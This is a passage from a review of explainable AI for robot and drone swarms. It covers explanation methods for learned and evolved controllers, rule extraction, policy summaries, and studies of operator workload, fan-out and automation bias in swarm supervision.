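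Suppose someone phones to report a survivor in a school yard where the operator's map shows nobody. The operator asks why the drones missed this person. The computer has these reports:

| Drone | Latest report | Age |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched the street north of the yard, found nobody | 10 seconds |
| 2 | Searched the street south of the yard, found nobody | 15 seconds |
| 3 | Searched the yard with a working camera, found nobody | 9 minutes |
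| 4 | Flying to the yard for a second look | 6 minutes |
| 5 | Has no contact with drones 3 and 4 | 20 seconds |

If the computer treats every report as current, it will explain that drone 3 searched the yard and failed to detect the person, and that drone 4 is on its way to check. The operator will probably wait for drone 4, which should have arrived minutes ago.

If the computer drops every report older than two minutes, it has no record of any drone searching the yard. Its records show only that two drones are out of contact, so it will attribute the missed casualty to a communication failure. The operator may try to restore the link, even though drone 3 had already reported finding nobody.

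If the computer keeps the old reports but marks their ages, the explanation becomes "Drone 3 found nobody in the yard 9 minutes ago. Drone 4 was going to check again but has been out of contact for 6 minutes." Drone 3 may have missed the person, the person may have arrived later, or drone 4 may have found them and been unable to report it. The operator can see that the best response is to send drone 2, which is nearby and in contact, without knowing which of these happened.

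A report's age is useful only if the computer counts from the moment of observation. If drone 3's report had spent two minutes passing through other drones, counting from its arrival would make it look two minutes newer than it was. The drones' clocks also have to agree. When Tarapore and colleagues offset their robots' clocks by an average of five seconds, the swarm's time to detect a faulty robot rose from 51 seconds to 127.

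The experts whom Naiseh and colleagues surveyed proposed that software should measure the soundness of an explanation before showing it to the operator. They also suggested that it might be better not to show information that doesn't match the swarm's current state. Naiseh and colleagues cite earlier studies that found that operators' mistakes accumulate when they act on outdated information.

The experts did not specify how to measure soundness. One could estimate the chance that each report is still true. If cameras fail about once every eight hours, there is a 98% chance that a camera that worked 9 minutes ago still works. If people looking for shelter enter an empty yard about once every half hour, the chance that it is still empty after 9 minutes is only 74%. Drone 3 has almost certainly moved since its last report. A single time limit for all reports would therefore either discard reliable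 information about the camera or keep useless information about the drone's position. These estimates depend on failure rates and human behaviour that nobody knows precisely during a disaster.

A more serious drawback of withholding outdated explanations is that it hides the drones that have lost contact, which are often the ones the operator most needs to ask about. An operator under pressure may take the empty space on the screen to mean that nothing is wrong. If the software withholds an explanation, it should at least show that it has done so, how old the last report is and which drone could provide a new one.

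## Tracing group behaviour to learned or evolved controllers

When an engineer has written a robot's rule by hand, the hard part of explaining the swarm is showing how that rule produces the group's behaviour. Many controllers now come from an automatic search. *Designing robot swarms* (Garzón Ramos and Hauert, 2024) describes how an engineer specifies a task and a computer searches for control software that lets the robots perform it together. In evolution, the computer tries many controllers, keeps the best and varies them. In reinforcement learning, the robots receive numerical rewards, and the computer adjusts their controllers to increase those rewards.

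Learning or evolution often produces a neural network, which uses thousands of numbers to turn sensor readings into actions. An engineer can look up every number and still not know when a drone will turn left. Explaining the swarm therefore requires working out what rule the network gives each robot, and then how that rule produces the group's behaviour. If trained drones crowd over one street, the operator needs to know what makes each drone turn towards it, and why the next street is left empty when many drones do this.

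### What one robot responds to

In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi and colleagues try to bridge both gaps. In one of their simulations, predators gain a point when they touch prey, and the prey lose one. The prey also receive a small penalty for using energy, but no reward for staying together. Even so, after training they line up and move closer together when predators are present.

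Each prey's network receives the positions and orientations of up to six predators and six other prey, relative to its own. To find out which of these inputs matter, the researchers used SHAP, a feature attribution method that divides the credit for a network's output among its inputs. Suppose a network has only two inputs, the nearest predator's position and a neighbour's orientation, and the prey does not turn when both have typical values. Changing only the predator's position to its real value makes the prey turn at 6 degrees per second, changing only the orientation makes it turn at 2, and changing both makes it turn at 10. The predator's position therefore adds 6 if it is changed first and 8 if it is changed second, and SHAP assigns it the average, 7. The orientation adds 2 or 4 and is assigned 3, so the two shares sum to the full 10.

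Mi and colleagues applied this to 50 prey over 500 time steps. The nearest predator's position had the strongest effect on how the prey turned. No input had much effect on how they accelerated, and prey forced to accelerate at the maximum rate still formed compact groups.

SHAP scores can mislead. In this study, the predator's east–west and north–south positions received different scores, although the simulated world has no preferred direction. The researchers attribute this to uneven training data and to the way the scores depend on context. They therefore retrained the prey with some inputs removed and tested the results with 20 random seeds. The prey still lined up and moved as a group without their neighbours' orientations, but coordination disappeared completely when relative positions were removed.

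The retraining shows which information a group needs in order to learn to coordinate. It doesn't prove that the original network ignored orientations, because a retrained network may have found another way to do the same job. Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2025) avoid this problem by changing values inside a controller without retraining it. Their simulated foragers swarm more strongly when they have little food stored, and some values inside the controller vary with the size of the store. When the researchers fixed those values to represent a smaller store, the foragers gathered sooner, so the values must have affected the gathering.

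When researchers can't easily apply SHAP to a robot's network, they sometimes explain a simpler model of it instead. For *Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control* (2026), researchers trained a second model to predict how much weight each robot's network gives to each neighbour. This model accounted for about 62% of the variation in those weights in new data. The paper warns that the SHAP scores describe the second model, so an operator who takes them as an explanation of the robot's network could be wrong about much of what the robot does.

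### An invisible robot at every location

Knowing that prey respond to the nearest predator does not yet explain why they form a group. For this step, Mi and colleagues developed the agent response map:

1. They freeze the simulation at one moment.
2. They place an invisible virtual prey at a location and calculate what it would sense there. The real animals can't see it, so they don't react.
3. They feed these readings into the trained network and record how sharply the virtual prey would turn.
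4. They repeat this across the whole area and colour each location by the result.

The maps contain sharp lines where the turning direction flips, and the real prey gather along them. The researchers recognised these lines as the boundaries of a Voronoi diagram, which divides an area into one zone for each predator. Every point in a zone is closer to that zone's predator than to any other.

This could produce a group. Suppose two predators are 100 metres apart and a prey is on the line between them, 30 metres from the left one. It moves away from that predator until it reaches the midpoint. If it went further, the right-hand predator would be closer, so the prey would turn back. Other prey between the two predators do the same and end up near the same boundary, where the predators are equally far away, even if none is attracted to another. Prey that follow this boundary also tend to face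 the same way, which may be why they can line up without sensing each other's orientations.

The researchers supported this reading with two measurements. The first was the map's gradient, or how quickly the turning response changes from one location to the next. It was about 40 at the boundaries and below 5 elsewhere. However, part of this difference arises because the simulation gives each prey a list of predators in order of distance, so the first entry switches from one predator to another exactly at the boundary. Almost any network that responded strongly to the nearest predator would produce a jump in the turning response there.

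The second measurement, the prey's actual distance from the boundary, is better evidence. While the predators stood still, the trained prey settled about 0.05 units from the boundary, and prey in three well-known hand-written flocking models settled about 0.10 units from it. When the predators moved, the trained prey followed the shifting boundary, and they were close to it again within 30 seconds after the predators stopped. After a sudden push, the trained prey stayed within 0.15 units of the boundary, while prey in all three hand-written models went farther.

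The open area in this simulation wraps around, so a prey that leaves on one side reappears on the other. In a real open field, prey could also escape outwards, and the boundary might matter less. Another test used a walled area and made every prey sense a predator at its own position, which removed any information about which way to flee. The prey circled steadily without hitting the walls.

In the other task, robots had to fill a target shape, such as a star or the letter B. Here the map showed the output of the critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training. At first the estimates were highest in the empty centre. As robots filled the centre, the peak moved towards the edge. This shift matches what the robots did, but it is less direct evidence than a map of turning, because a separate network chooses the robots' movements.

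All of these results come from simulations. The software produces a coloured map, but a person has to recognise the lines on it and interpret them geometrically. Another analyst might have said that the prey gather where they are farthest from danger. The two descriptions agree when there are two predators, but with only one there is no boundary between zones, so the geometric description would predict nothing. The researchers did not test whether operators could understand the maps or use them to predict where a group would go.

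### Controllers that people can read

Another approach is to make the controller readable from the start. Jin and colleagues describe a swarm by its density and trained a network to set physical quantities such as the rate at which robots spread out. When the swarm forages, an engineer can watch these settings change as the robots go from searching to gathering at food and then returning to the nest. The engineer can't tell from the settings why the network changed them at a particular moment.

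Engineers can also copy a finished network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees built from 100,000 examples of what robots sensed and did. The researchers measured fidelity, the share of 20,000 other examples in which the tree and the network chose the same action. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) measures accuracy the same way and adds a preference for compact results, which are easier to read.

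Each robot's decision tree had about 1,800 questions, with up to 15 in a row. Nobody could take in a tree of that size, but an engineer could follow the 15 or fewer questions behind one action. Counting the questions about each variable also gives an overview. For example, distance to the nearest target accounted for 18% of them.

A decision tree that closely matches one robot's controller can still make many errors across a group. Suppose the tree matches the network's decisions 95% of the time and 20 drones each make one decision a second. On average, one drone every second would do something the tree does not predict, and its neighbours would react to it.

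Evolved behaviour trees avoid copying errors because the readable tree is the controller. A behaviour tree is a branching list of checks and actions that the robot runs through at regular intervals. Jones, Studley and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving behaviour trees for swarm robotics*, evolved one for 25 small robots that had to carry imaginary food to a nest. They supplied the possible checks and movements, and a score for the amount of food delivered. After 1.1 million simulations, and some tidying by hand, the best tree had three parts:

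- Outside the food area, move forward.
- Inside it, alternate between turning left and moving forward until outside.
- If that fails, turn left some more.

A reader can even find a useless check in the third part of the tree. It tests whether the robot has come 59 mm closer to the nest in half a second, but these robots travel only about 8 mm a second. The tree worked both in simulation and on real robots, though it scored lower on the real robots (0.058, compared with 0.075 in simulation).

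Jones and colleagues say that understanding such a tree does not make it possible to predict what the swarm will do. In a later example, *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors* (2019), Jones, Winfield and colleagues had nine robots evolve their own trees for pushing a frisbee towards one side of an arena. They chose a tree with 134 nodes and used software to remove the parts that had no effect, which left nine nodes. To check for mistakes in the reduction, they simulated nine robots for 60 seconds with each version and looked for any difference in the logs of every position, sensor reading and motor command.

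Besides collision avoidance, the short tree has two behaviours. If the frisbee is not straight ahead, the robot drives in an anticlockwise curve until it sees the frisbee, then turns towards it. If the frisbee is straight ahead, the robot pushes only when it is facing roughly the right way, and any error in its heading makes it turn further off course.

A single robot therefore pushes badly and may move the frisbee in circles. Two robots side by side can push it steadily because, when the frisbee drifts to one side, they change how much time they spend in each behaviour and bring it back. Nothing in the tree describes this cooperation, which the researchers found by simulating one robot and then two. In further simulations, adding robots increased performance more than proportionally, up to a swarm of seven.

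They then used what they had learned to adjust four numbers in the tree by hand, so that a single robot would push more steadily. In 1,000 simulated runs the swarm's average score rose from 0.27 to 0.30, and a single robot's score rose from 0.039 to 0.12. This supports their explanation, although trying new values without it might also have improved the score.

### Recovering rules from a swarm's movements

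Sometimes nobody has access to the controller, for example when the swarm belongs to someone else. Alharthi, Abdallah and Hauert (2022), in *Automatic Extraction of Understandable Controllers from Video Observations of Swarm behaviors*, start from the robots' paths and search for a behaviour tree that would produce similar ones. Their program works as follows:

1. It calculates eight measurements of the observed swarm over time, such as its centre, its radius and the average distance between nearest neighbours.
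2. It generates 50 random trees, each combining three of nine possible movements. These include moving towards neighbours, moving away from them, moving randomly and heading north-east.
3. It simulates 20 robots with each tree and takes the same eight measurements.
4. It keeps the trees whose measurements are closest to the original's, changes and recombines them, and repeats the process for 30 generations.

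The researchers tested the program on simulated swarms, so they knew the true trees. The table shows how often the program recovered the exact tree. They also scored how similar the text of the recovered tree was to that of the true tree, from 0 to 1, and the average for trees with three movements was 0.87. The number of possible trees is based on the assumption that a movement can appear more than once and that order does not matter, which agrees with the researchers' figure of about 3,000 for six movements.

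| Movements in the tree | Possible trees | Exact recoveries out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 165 | 75 |
| 4 | 495 | 70 |
| 5 | 1,287 | 57 |
| 6 | 3,003 | 43 |

These results are far better than guessing, but the search space is small. In 30 generations of 50 trees, the program can run 1,500 simulations, enough to try every three-movement tree several times. It still missed a quarter of them, partly because different trees can produce similar motion. Random motion was the hardest to recover. The program missed it in 22 of 37 cases, and in 18 of those 22 it labelled the motion as avoiding neighbours.

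An operator who received that report would have a false explanation of a real pattern. The program would also do worse on a swarm whose robots did something outside its list of nine movements, because it always returns its best match and cannot report that none of its trees is right. With a real swarm of unknown origin, nobody could check the answer against the true tree.

### Summaries of what trained robots do

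An operator may have little use for a controller's inner workings and want to know only which robots will do which tasks, and in what order. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, produce such summaries by observing trained robots, without inspecting the network that controls them.

A person chooses yes-or-no facts to track, such as whether a robot has detected a victim. The software records many runs, treats all moments when these facts are the same as one situation, and counts how often each situation leads to each of the others. For three robots that had to rescue a victim, clear an obstacle and put out a fire, this gave 63 situations and 577 transitions. The software then finds the most probable route from start to finish and turns it into a chart. In this case, the chart shows a drone and a ground robot rescuing the victim,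 then two ground robots removing the obstacle, then the drone fighting the fire.

The software can use the same records to answer questions about when robots do something, why they don't do it and what they do under certain conditions. To answer "When does the drone rescue the victim?", it separates situations in which the rescue happens from those in which it doesn't, then looks for the shortest logical rule that distinguishes them. Its answer initially included irrelevant facts about the fire, so the researchers told it which robots and facts were relevant to each task. It then answered that the drone rescues the victim when both the drone and one of the ground robots have detected the victim. With this information, the software answered within seconds for up to 19 robots, while without it, the software failed to answer some questions within an hour for five.

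Boggess and colleagues call the summaries sound because every step in them occurred at least once in the recorded runs. This guarantee covers only single steps, so a chart could join steps from different runs into a sequence that occurred in none of them. Even the most probable route may be unlikely. For example, if each of seven steps has an 80% chance, the robots will follow the whole route only about 21% of the time.

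The researchers tested the explanations on 116 people, mostly aged 18 to 24. People answered an average of 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly with charts and 0.9 with animations of the same behaviour. They scored 5.2 out of 6 with the filtered answers and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones. The statistical tests appear to have treated each person's answers as independent, which overstates the precision of the results, but the differences are large.

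This method assumes that the software has access to all the robots' states at once. In a swarm, each robot may record only its own tasks, with no shared clock. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) describes a way to combine such records into a diagram that shows an order only where the records establish one. Suppose drone 1 did task A and then helped drone 2 with task C, while drone 3 did task B alone. The diagram puts A before C but leaves B unconnected, because B could have happened before or after either. If an operator asks when the drones do task C, the software answers that A must be complete and that B may need to be.

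The researchers proved that the diagram for one run always includes each robot's full sequence of tasks and never contradicts its order, but the proof does not extend to other runs. In one simulation with nine robots and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, although these fell into a few groups of similar shape. The explanations can also be too uncertain to help. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, one set of explanations contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

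People did better with these explanations too. In a study with 20 people, participants correctly answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions with the new summaries and 3.1 with a separate chart for each robot. In another, 21 people predicted the robots' behaviour significantly better with the new answers. The explanations used for comparison were weak, since the researchers had to adapt them from methods for single robots and these versions left out cooperation. Participants also answered survey questions rather than supervising a mission.

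Both kinds of summary describe conditions that accompany an action, which may not be its causes. If the drones always finish task A before task C, the software may report that A is required, even if the network would start C without it. Finding out would require an experiment, such as blocking A in a simulation and seeing whether the drones still do C.

### When two swarms behave alike

A program that recovers rules from movement needs a way to test whether two swarms behave alike. Jesus and Kuckling (2026), in *How Swarms Differ*, tested how reliable such comparisons are. They simulated six behaviours: aggregation, dispersion, two kinds of flocking and two kinds of random movement. They compared these behaviours using four sets of measurements, including the eight from Alharthi and colleagues, and four ways to calculate similarity.

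When compared on those eight measurements using cosine similarity, a standard formula, aggregation and dispersion scored 0.86 out of 1, while the two kinds of flocking scored 0.83. By this measure, a swarm that is bunching up resembles one that is spreading out more than the two kinds of flocking resemble each other.

Cosine similarity compares the proportions between measurements and ignores their overall size. A swarm with a radius of 10 metres and a spacing of 2 metres therefore scores 1, the maximum, against a swarm with a radius of 50 metres and a spacing of 10 metres, although the second is five times as wide. A different formula, which counts how often robots are in each of several states, clearly separated flocking from aggregation using the same eight measurements. Jesus and Kuckling conclude that the choice of formula affects the scores at least as much as the behaviours do.

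They also trained software to name the behaviour from the measurements. Its accuracy on new data ranged from 35% to 49%, depending on the set of measurements, compared with about 17% for guessing. Each sample covered only half a second, which probably made the task harder, because a slowly gathering group looks much like a slowly dispersing one over so short a time.

These results give reason for caution about rule extraction, because Alharthi and colleagues compared swarms by Euclidean distance (the straight-line distance between two sets of measurements), which Jesus and Kuckling found also performed poorly. The measure worked well enough to recover 75 of 100 simple trees, but it could fail on swarms with a wider range of behaviours.

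How closely a controller should match the original depends on the purpose of the comparison. A shortened behaviour tree should produce logs identical to the original's, because it should do exactly what the original did. That standard is too strict for a rule recovered from movement, since two runs of the same swarm can differ by chance. Similar group measurements are easier to achieve, but robots with different rules can produce them, as the robots that circled for four different reasons did.

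Operators most need to know whether two swarms would respond alike to a change. A researcher who has recovered a tree could test this by removing one robot from both the original simulation and the copy, adding an obstacle to both, and comparing the results.

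## How much detail an operator can use

The methods for explaining decisions, routes, faults and trained controllers can produce far more explanations than an operator has time to read. If each of 100 drones has one event worth explaining every ten minutes, the operator receives an explanation every six seconds on average. A designer therefore has to decide which explanations the operator should see, when, and in how much detail.

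### How explanations grow with the swarm

The experts Naiseh and colleagues surveyed said the complexity of generating explanations grows exponentially with the number of robots. One warned of "an extreme cost" at 100 robots. Whether they are right depends on what the computer has to search to find the explanation.

| Quantity | Formula for n robots | 10 robots | 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports, one per robot | n | 10 | 100 |
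| Links, if each robot has four neighbours | 2n | 20 | 200 |
| Pairs of robots | n(n − 1)/2 | 45 | 4,950 |
| Possible groups of one or more robots | 2ⁿ − 1 | 1,023 | about 10³⁰ |
| Possible joint states, if each robot has four states | 4ⁿ | about 1 million | about 10⁶⁰ |

Only the last two quantities grow exponentially. An explanation of a past event usually needs neither, because the swarm went through one sequence of joint states and the computer can ignore the other possible sequences. For example, to find out why a drone at the back of a formation stopped, the computer can follow the links from neighbour to neighbour until it reaches the drone that stopped first.

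Exponential growth is an obstacle when it isn't known which robots caused an event and the computer tests every possible group. If each test is a one-second simulation, the search takes 17 minutes for 10 robots and far longer than the age of the universe for 100. Testing only single robots and pairs would take 84 minutes for 100 robots, but would miss any cause that required three or more robots acting together. The experts' claim is therefore true of an exhaustive search for causes, but not of explanations in general.

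Another expert said that the amount of irrelevant information grows exponentially, but the number of records grows more slowly than that. A swarm of 100 robots produces ten times as many status reports as a swarm of 10, and about 110 times as many messages if every robot writes to every other. Even tenfold growth is too much for a person, whose reading speed stays the same.

Suppose each drone is searching, relaying messages, recharging or stopped, and the display summarises the swarm by showing only how many drones are in each state. The operator reads four numbers whether the swarm has 10 drones or 100. A swarm of 100 drones has 176,851 possible summaries, compared with about 10⁶⁰ joint states, because the summary leaves out which drone is in which state. If the display shows that three drones have stopped, there are 161,700 possible sets of three. Three neighbours might have flown into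 the same patch of bad reception, while three scattered drones more likely have separate faults. Showing where the stopped drones are would restore this information and give the operator little more to read.

Commands also don't have to get more complicated as a swarm grows. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a system in which the operator uses touchscreen gestures to show how the robots should spread over an area, and the same gesture works for any number of robots. The robots arrange themselves to match, and the operator watches their progress on plots and a map. But if one corner of the area stays empty, the operator has to look at individual robots, because a few of them may be the cause.

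### How many robots one person can supervise

Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can supervise. They estimate it from how long a robot can work alone and how much of the operator's time it then needs. If a drone works alone for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one person can keep ten drones working.

Field exercises have involved many more robots. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency tested mixed swarms of ground and air vehicles at Army urban training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the commanders' workload and concluded that one person can deploy 100 robots on real-world missions. According to Oregon State University, where Adams works, the commanders chose a prepared manoeuvre, called a play, and made small adjustments to it instead of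 driving the vehicles. Every ten minutes they reported their workload, stress and fatigue.

Adams explains in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the commanders' estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that they still completed their missions. Workload reports ten minutes apart could easily miss such short peaks, so a display that adapts to workload would need a more continuous measure. ZME Science reports that the peaks often came when a commander had to generate new tactics or reassess task assignments, and that these demands mattered more than the number of robots. People usually change a plan when something unexpected has happened, so an operator is also likely to want an explanation at these moments, when they may have the least time to read it.

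An operator can complete a mission without understanding everything the swarm did. For example, a commander can succeed with a play without knowing why three vehicles dropped out. Other people may also have dealt with some of the faults. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes an experiment in which a health engineer and field staff did this, though the experiment was meant to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

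*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested what operators know about individual drones. The FleetScape headset display shows a miniature three-dimensional city, with small models of the drones inspecting its buildings. Six experienced pilots each supervised simulated fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes at a time. The drones mostly flew by themselves, and the pilots responded to problems such as lost satellite positioning. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked about the drones and the mission.

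| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (ten-point scale) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected by the fleet | 198 | 382 | about 480 |

Awareness of drone status fell sharply between 5 and 10 drones. The study had only six pilots, so the small difference between 10 and 15 drones could easily be chance. The questions may have caused some of the fall, because larger fleets had more positioning failures and a complete answer had to cover more drones.

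As the fleet grew from 5 to 15 drones, pilots scored higher on perceiving which buildings had active drones (from 0.65 to 0.80) but lower on understanding how many buildings had finished surfaces (from 0.85 to 0.58). Xu and colleagues credit the first change to the live scans that appeared on the miniature buildings. But there were only five buildings, so with 15 drones "all of them" may often have been the right answer.

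The larger fleets still did more work, so output alone would favor 15 drones. Output per drone fell at that size, but this may be partly because the fleet had inspected about 90% of the 532 available points and was running out of points to inspect. Most of the professional pilots, however, considered five drones realistic for real flights, and one described ten as "pushing it".

The pilots also intervened more with five drones than with 15, rearranging routes to finish buildings sooner. With 15, they mostly let the drones fly and dealt with alerts. Xu and colleagues estimate a fan-out of 10.6 from the times in their simulation, and treat it as an upper limit because poor radio links and real danger would demand more attention. This is consistent with the field exercises with 100 robots, because choosing a play for a large group takes much less knowledge of each robot than finding out why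 one has stopped.

### When the number of robots changes

A swarm can lose or gain members during a mission, and the operator's workload may not adjust immediately. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed people seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared in each clip, and people reported its colour and then rated their workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, 16 people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the swarm size changed by at most two between clips. In the second, 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16.

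People tended to report a higher workload when the swarm had just shrunk by two drones than when it had already been at the smaller size. When it had just grown by two or four, they tended to report a lower workload than when it had already been at the larger size. Hunt and colleagues suggest that effort lingers after a demanding period and that gradual growth helps people adjust. When the swarm changed by eight or more drones, the differences in reported workload disappeared, but people became less accurate after increases and more accurate after decreases.

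A simpler explanation is that people may have repeated their previous rating when the swarm looked much the same, and reconsidered only after an obvious change. The clips were also far shorter than a mission, and a computer could detect a missing drone automatically. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about showing an operator more detail as soon as a few drones leave to recharge. Hunt and colleagues also suggest using large changes to reset an operator's workload, but this would be risky when the swarm is growing, given the drop in accuracy.

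### When two drones explain themselves at once

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) tested explanations in a search with four drones. When a drone changed its behaviour, a label appeared beside it on the map and a larger box gave its action, the reason and the changes in speed and height. They showed explanations without waiting for a request, because operators have little time during a search.

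Twenty-six students from a class on drone software watched recordings of these missions in a design exercise. The researchers report that 83% could not understand or check all the events that happened at the same time. (This is not a whole number of 26 people, so the percentage may leave some of them out.) They then made four changes:

- They put the relevant video frames inside the explanation box, so that the operator could check a drone's reason without looking elsewhere.
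- They showed the large box only when the drone's confidence in its decision was below a threshold. Otherwise, a coloured border marked a drone that was acting on its own decision.
- They put the event and the response together in a short label beside the drone, such as mist and "flying lower and slower".
- They added a blinking controller icon for emergencies in which a person had to take over.

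In the next study, 78 online workers without drone experience each watched one of five videos of about 90 seconds, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. Three of the videos showed two events at once, and in two of those, one drone correctly detected a person while another reported mist that was not there. Among the workers who saw short explanations, 64% were aware of both reported events and the drones' responses, compared with 48% of those who saw detailed explanations.

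This is only weak evidence for shorter explanations, because a difference of this size could be chance even if all 78 workers had watched one of these two videos. Short explanations also didn't make the task feel easier. The median workload score was 86 with short explanations and 84.5 with detailed ones, both higher than the 66 and 72.5 for videos with a single event. The most common complaint was that things happened too fast.

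An operator can also be aware of a drone's report without knowing whether it is true. In the video with short explanations, six of the seven experienced viewers knew what both drones were doing, but only two noticed that the mist report was wrong. When one event occurred, more than 80% of the workers checked the drone's video or wanted to. In the two videos with the false mist report, only about 20% said they looked at both drones' videos.

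Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations worsened automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without questioning it. Workers answered 23% of questions about the mission correctly for a video where a drone mistook an object for a person, compared with 62.5% for a video where a drone correctly detected mist. Five of the seven experienced viewers also believed the object was a person.

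People often accepted false explanations, but these results can't show whether explanations made them less critical, because no group watched the videos without explanations. The two single-event videos also differed in difficulty, with ten of the fifteen comments about objects being hard to recognise coming from the video with the false person. Some viewers may have accepted the drone's report because they couldn't see well enough to challenge it.

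The researchers also found that workers correctly reported about four details on average, however many events there were, and they recommend showing no more than four critical pieces of information. Four is a sensible starting point for a design, but the average comes from people who answered questions about a short recording. Operators might manage more with training, or fewer if they are also commanding the drones.

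### Filtering explanations

A computer can leave out some explanations instead of shortening all of them. Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues tested this in *Human-agent Explainability* with 27 students who watched simulated drones deliver packages. Eleven received no explanations, eight received all of them, and eight received only those above a set priority.

The students who received full or filtered explanations rated their understanding higher than those who received none, with medians of 4 and 3 out of 5. Students with full explanations tended to agree more than those with filtered ones that watching once was enough to understand the simulation, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In the last part, which had ten drones, they were also more likely to find the explanations too detailed. Filtering therefore reduced complaints about detail, but the experiment did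 not show that it improved understanding.

The same group then compared different kinds of filtering in *The Quest of Parsimonious XAI* (2021). In the system they describe, each drone keeps a list of facts about its surroundings and a list of its current intentions. It generates an explanation when the number of items added to or removed from either list exceeds a threshold. This avoids reports such as "still flying", but counting changes is a crude measure of importance. With a threshold of one, a drone would not explain a camera failure that changed one fact and none of its intentions.

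A program called the assistant collects the explanations and filters them. A fixed filter removes explanations below a certain priority. An adaptive filter shortens contrastive explanations, removes some explanations or does both, depending on which of three thresholds the number of waiting explanations exceeds. For example, it might shorten "drone 1 is going to package 2 instead of package 1, because another drone delivered package 1" by leaving out "instead of package 1".

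Ninety volunteers watched the same simulation online, in three groups of 30. All three groups had some form of filtering.

| Measure | Fixed filter | Adaptive filter | Adaptive filter with contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own understanding of the simulation (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Explanation improved understanding (1 to 5) | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Estimated number of problems (actual number 12) | 3.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
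| Estimated number of packages delivered (actual number 30) | 15.0 | 20.1 | 24.1 |

Mualla and colleagues analysed six questions about understanding in detail. People who had the adaptive filter with contrastive explanations gave significantly higher ratings on all six than people who had the fixed filter. People who had the adaptive filter alone gave significantly higher ratings than the fixed-filter group on three. Adding contrastive explanations to the adaptive filter raised most of the average ratings further, but those differences could be due to chance. The researchers found no clear effect on trust.

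The estimates are more useful than the ratings because they can be checked against the actual number of problems. All three groups underestimated it, and the group with the fixed filter missed the most. The filter may have removed reports of some problems, or people may have overlooked them. A good estimate doesn't prove that someone understood the problems, since people did not have to say what had gone wrong.

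Naiseh and colleagues overstate the findings of this research. They write that people preferred filtered explanations to detailed ones or none, and that filtering increased their trust and understanding. They cite the 2021 paper for this, but the comparison comes from the experiment with 27 students, and neither paper's results support their claim.

### Heatmaps and individual drones

A designer can also replace many small reports with one picture. In *Designing a User-Centered Interaction Interface for Human–Swarm Teaming*, Divband Soorati, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed 100 people two 35-second videos of 50 simulated drones. The first showed each drone as a dot, and the second showed a heatmap of their density. People then chose which display they would prefer in different situations.

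| Situation | Prefer dots | Prefer heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| A larger swarm | 21 | 79 |
| Little time | 28 | 72 |
| Showing motion and coverage | 31 | 69 |
| Detecting errors | 74 | 26 |
| Transparency to the operator | 44 | 56 |

The difference for transparency could be chance. People also rated the heatmap more usable overall, but they always saw it second, when they already knew what the simulation looked like. Nobody had to find a fault or make a decision, so the study measured what people expected to help them. The experiments in which operators helped swarms choose sites are better evidence for group displays. In those experiments, people with a group display made more correct decisions than people who saw every drone.

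The preference for dots when looking for errors makes sense because a heatmap, like a group average, can easily hide one stopped drone. Divband Soorati and colleagues suggest using the heatmap as the main display and showing individual drones for diagnosis. In a search-and-rescue study, Ahlskog (2024) also found that a heatmap-guided interface reduced mental effort and increased trust. More trust is useful only if the display is accurate, as the false reports of mist and people show.

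### Explaining and acting in time

Reading an explanation takes time that the operator could spend acting. One expert in the xSwarm survey warned that reading during an emergency could distract an operator and delay the response. Naiseh and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people ignored explanations that seemed to get in the way of their task.

An explanation is worth reading when it saves more time than it takes to read. Suppose seven out of ten unexpected stops are planned recharges and three are faults. Waiting during a fault wastes five minutes, and so does interrupting a recharge. Without an explanation, the operator's best choice is to wait every time, which wastes an average of 90 seconds per stop. An explanation that is always right and takes 20 seconds to read reduces the loss to 20 seconds.

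If the explanation is wrong one time in ten and the operator always believes it, the average loss is 20 + 0.1 × 300 = 50 seconds, which is still an improvement. If it is wrong one time in four, the average loss is 95 seconds and the operator would do better without it. Automation bias therefore affects how accurate an explanation has to be. An operator who catches some of the mistakes can benefit from a less reliable explanation, as long as checking doesn't take too long.

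The time available also matters. If a drone will crash in 10 seconds, an explanation that takes 20 seconds to read is useless. The display should show what the operator has to do and leave the reason for later. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's blinking icon does this. In a video where a drone could not return to base and needed a person to land it, six of the seven experienced viewers noticed the failure and said they would have taken control.

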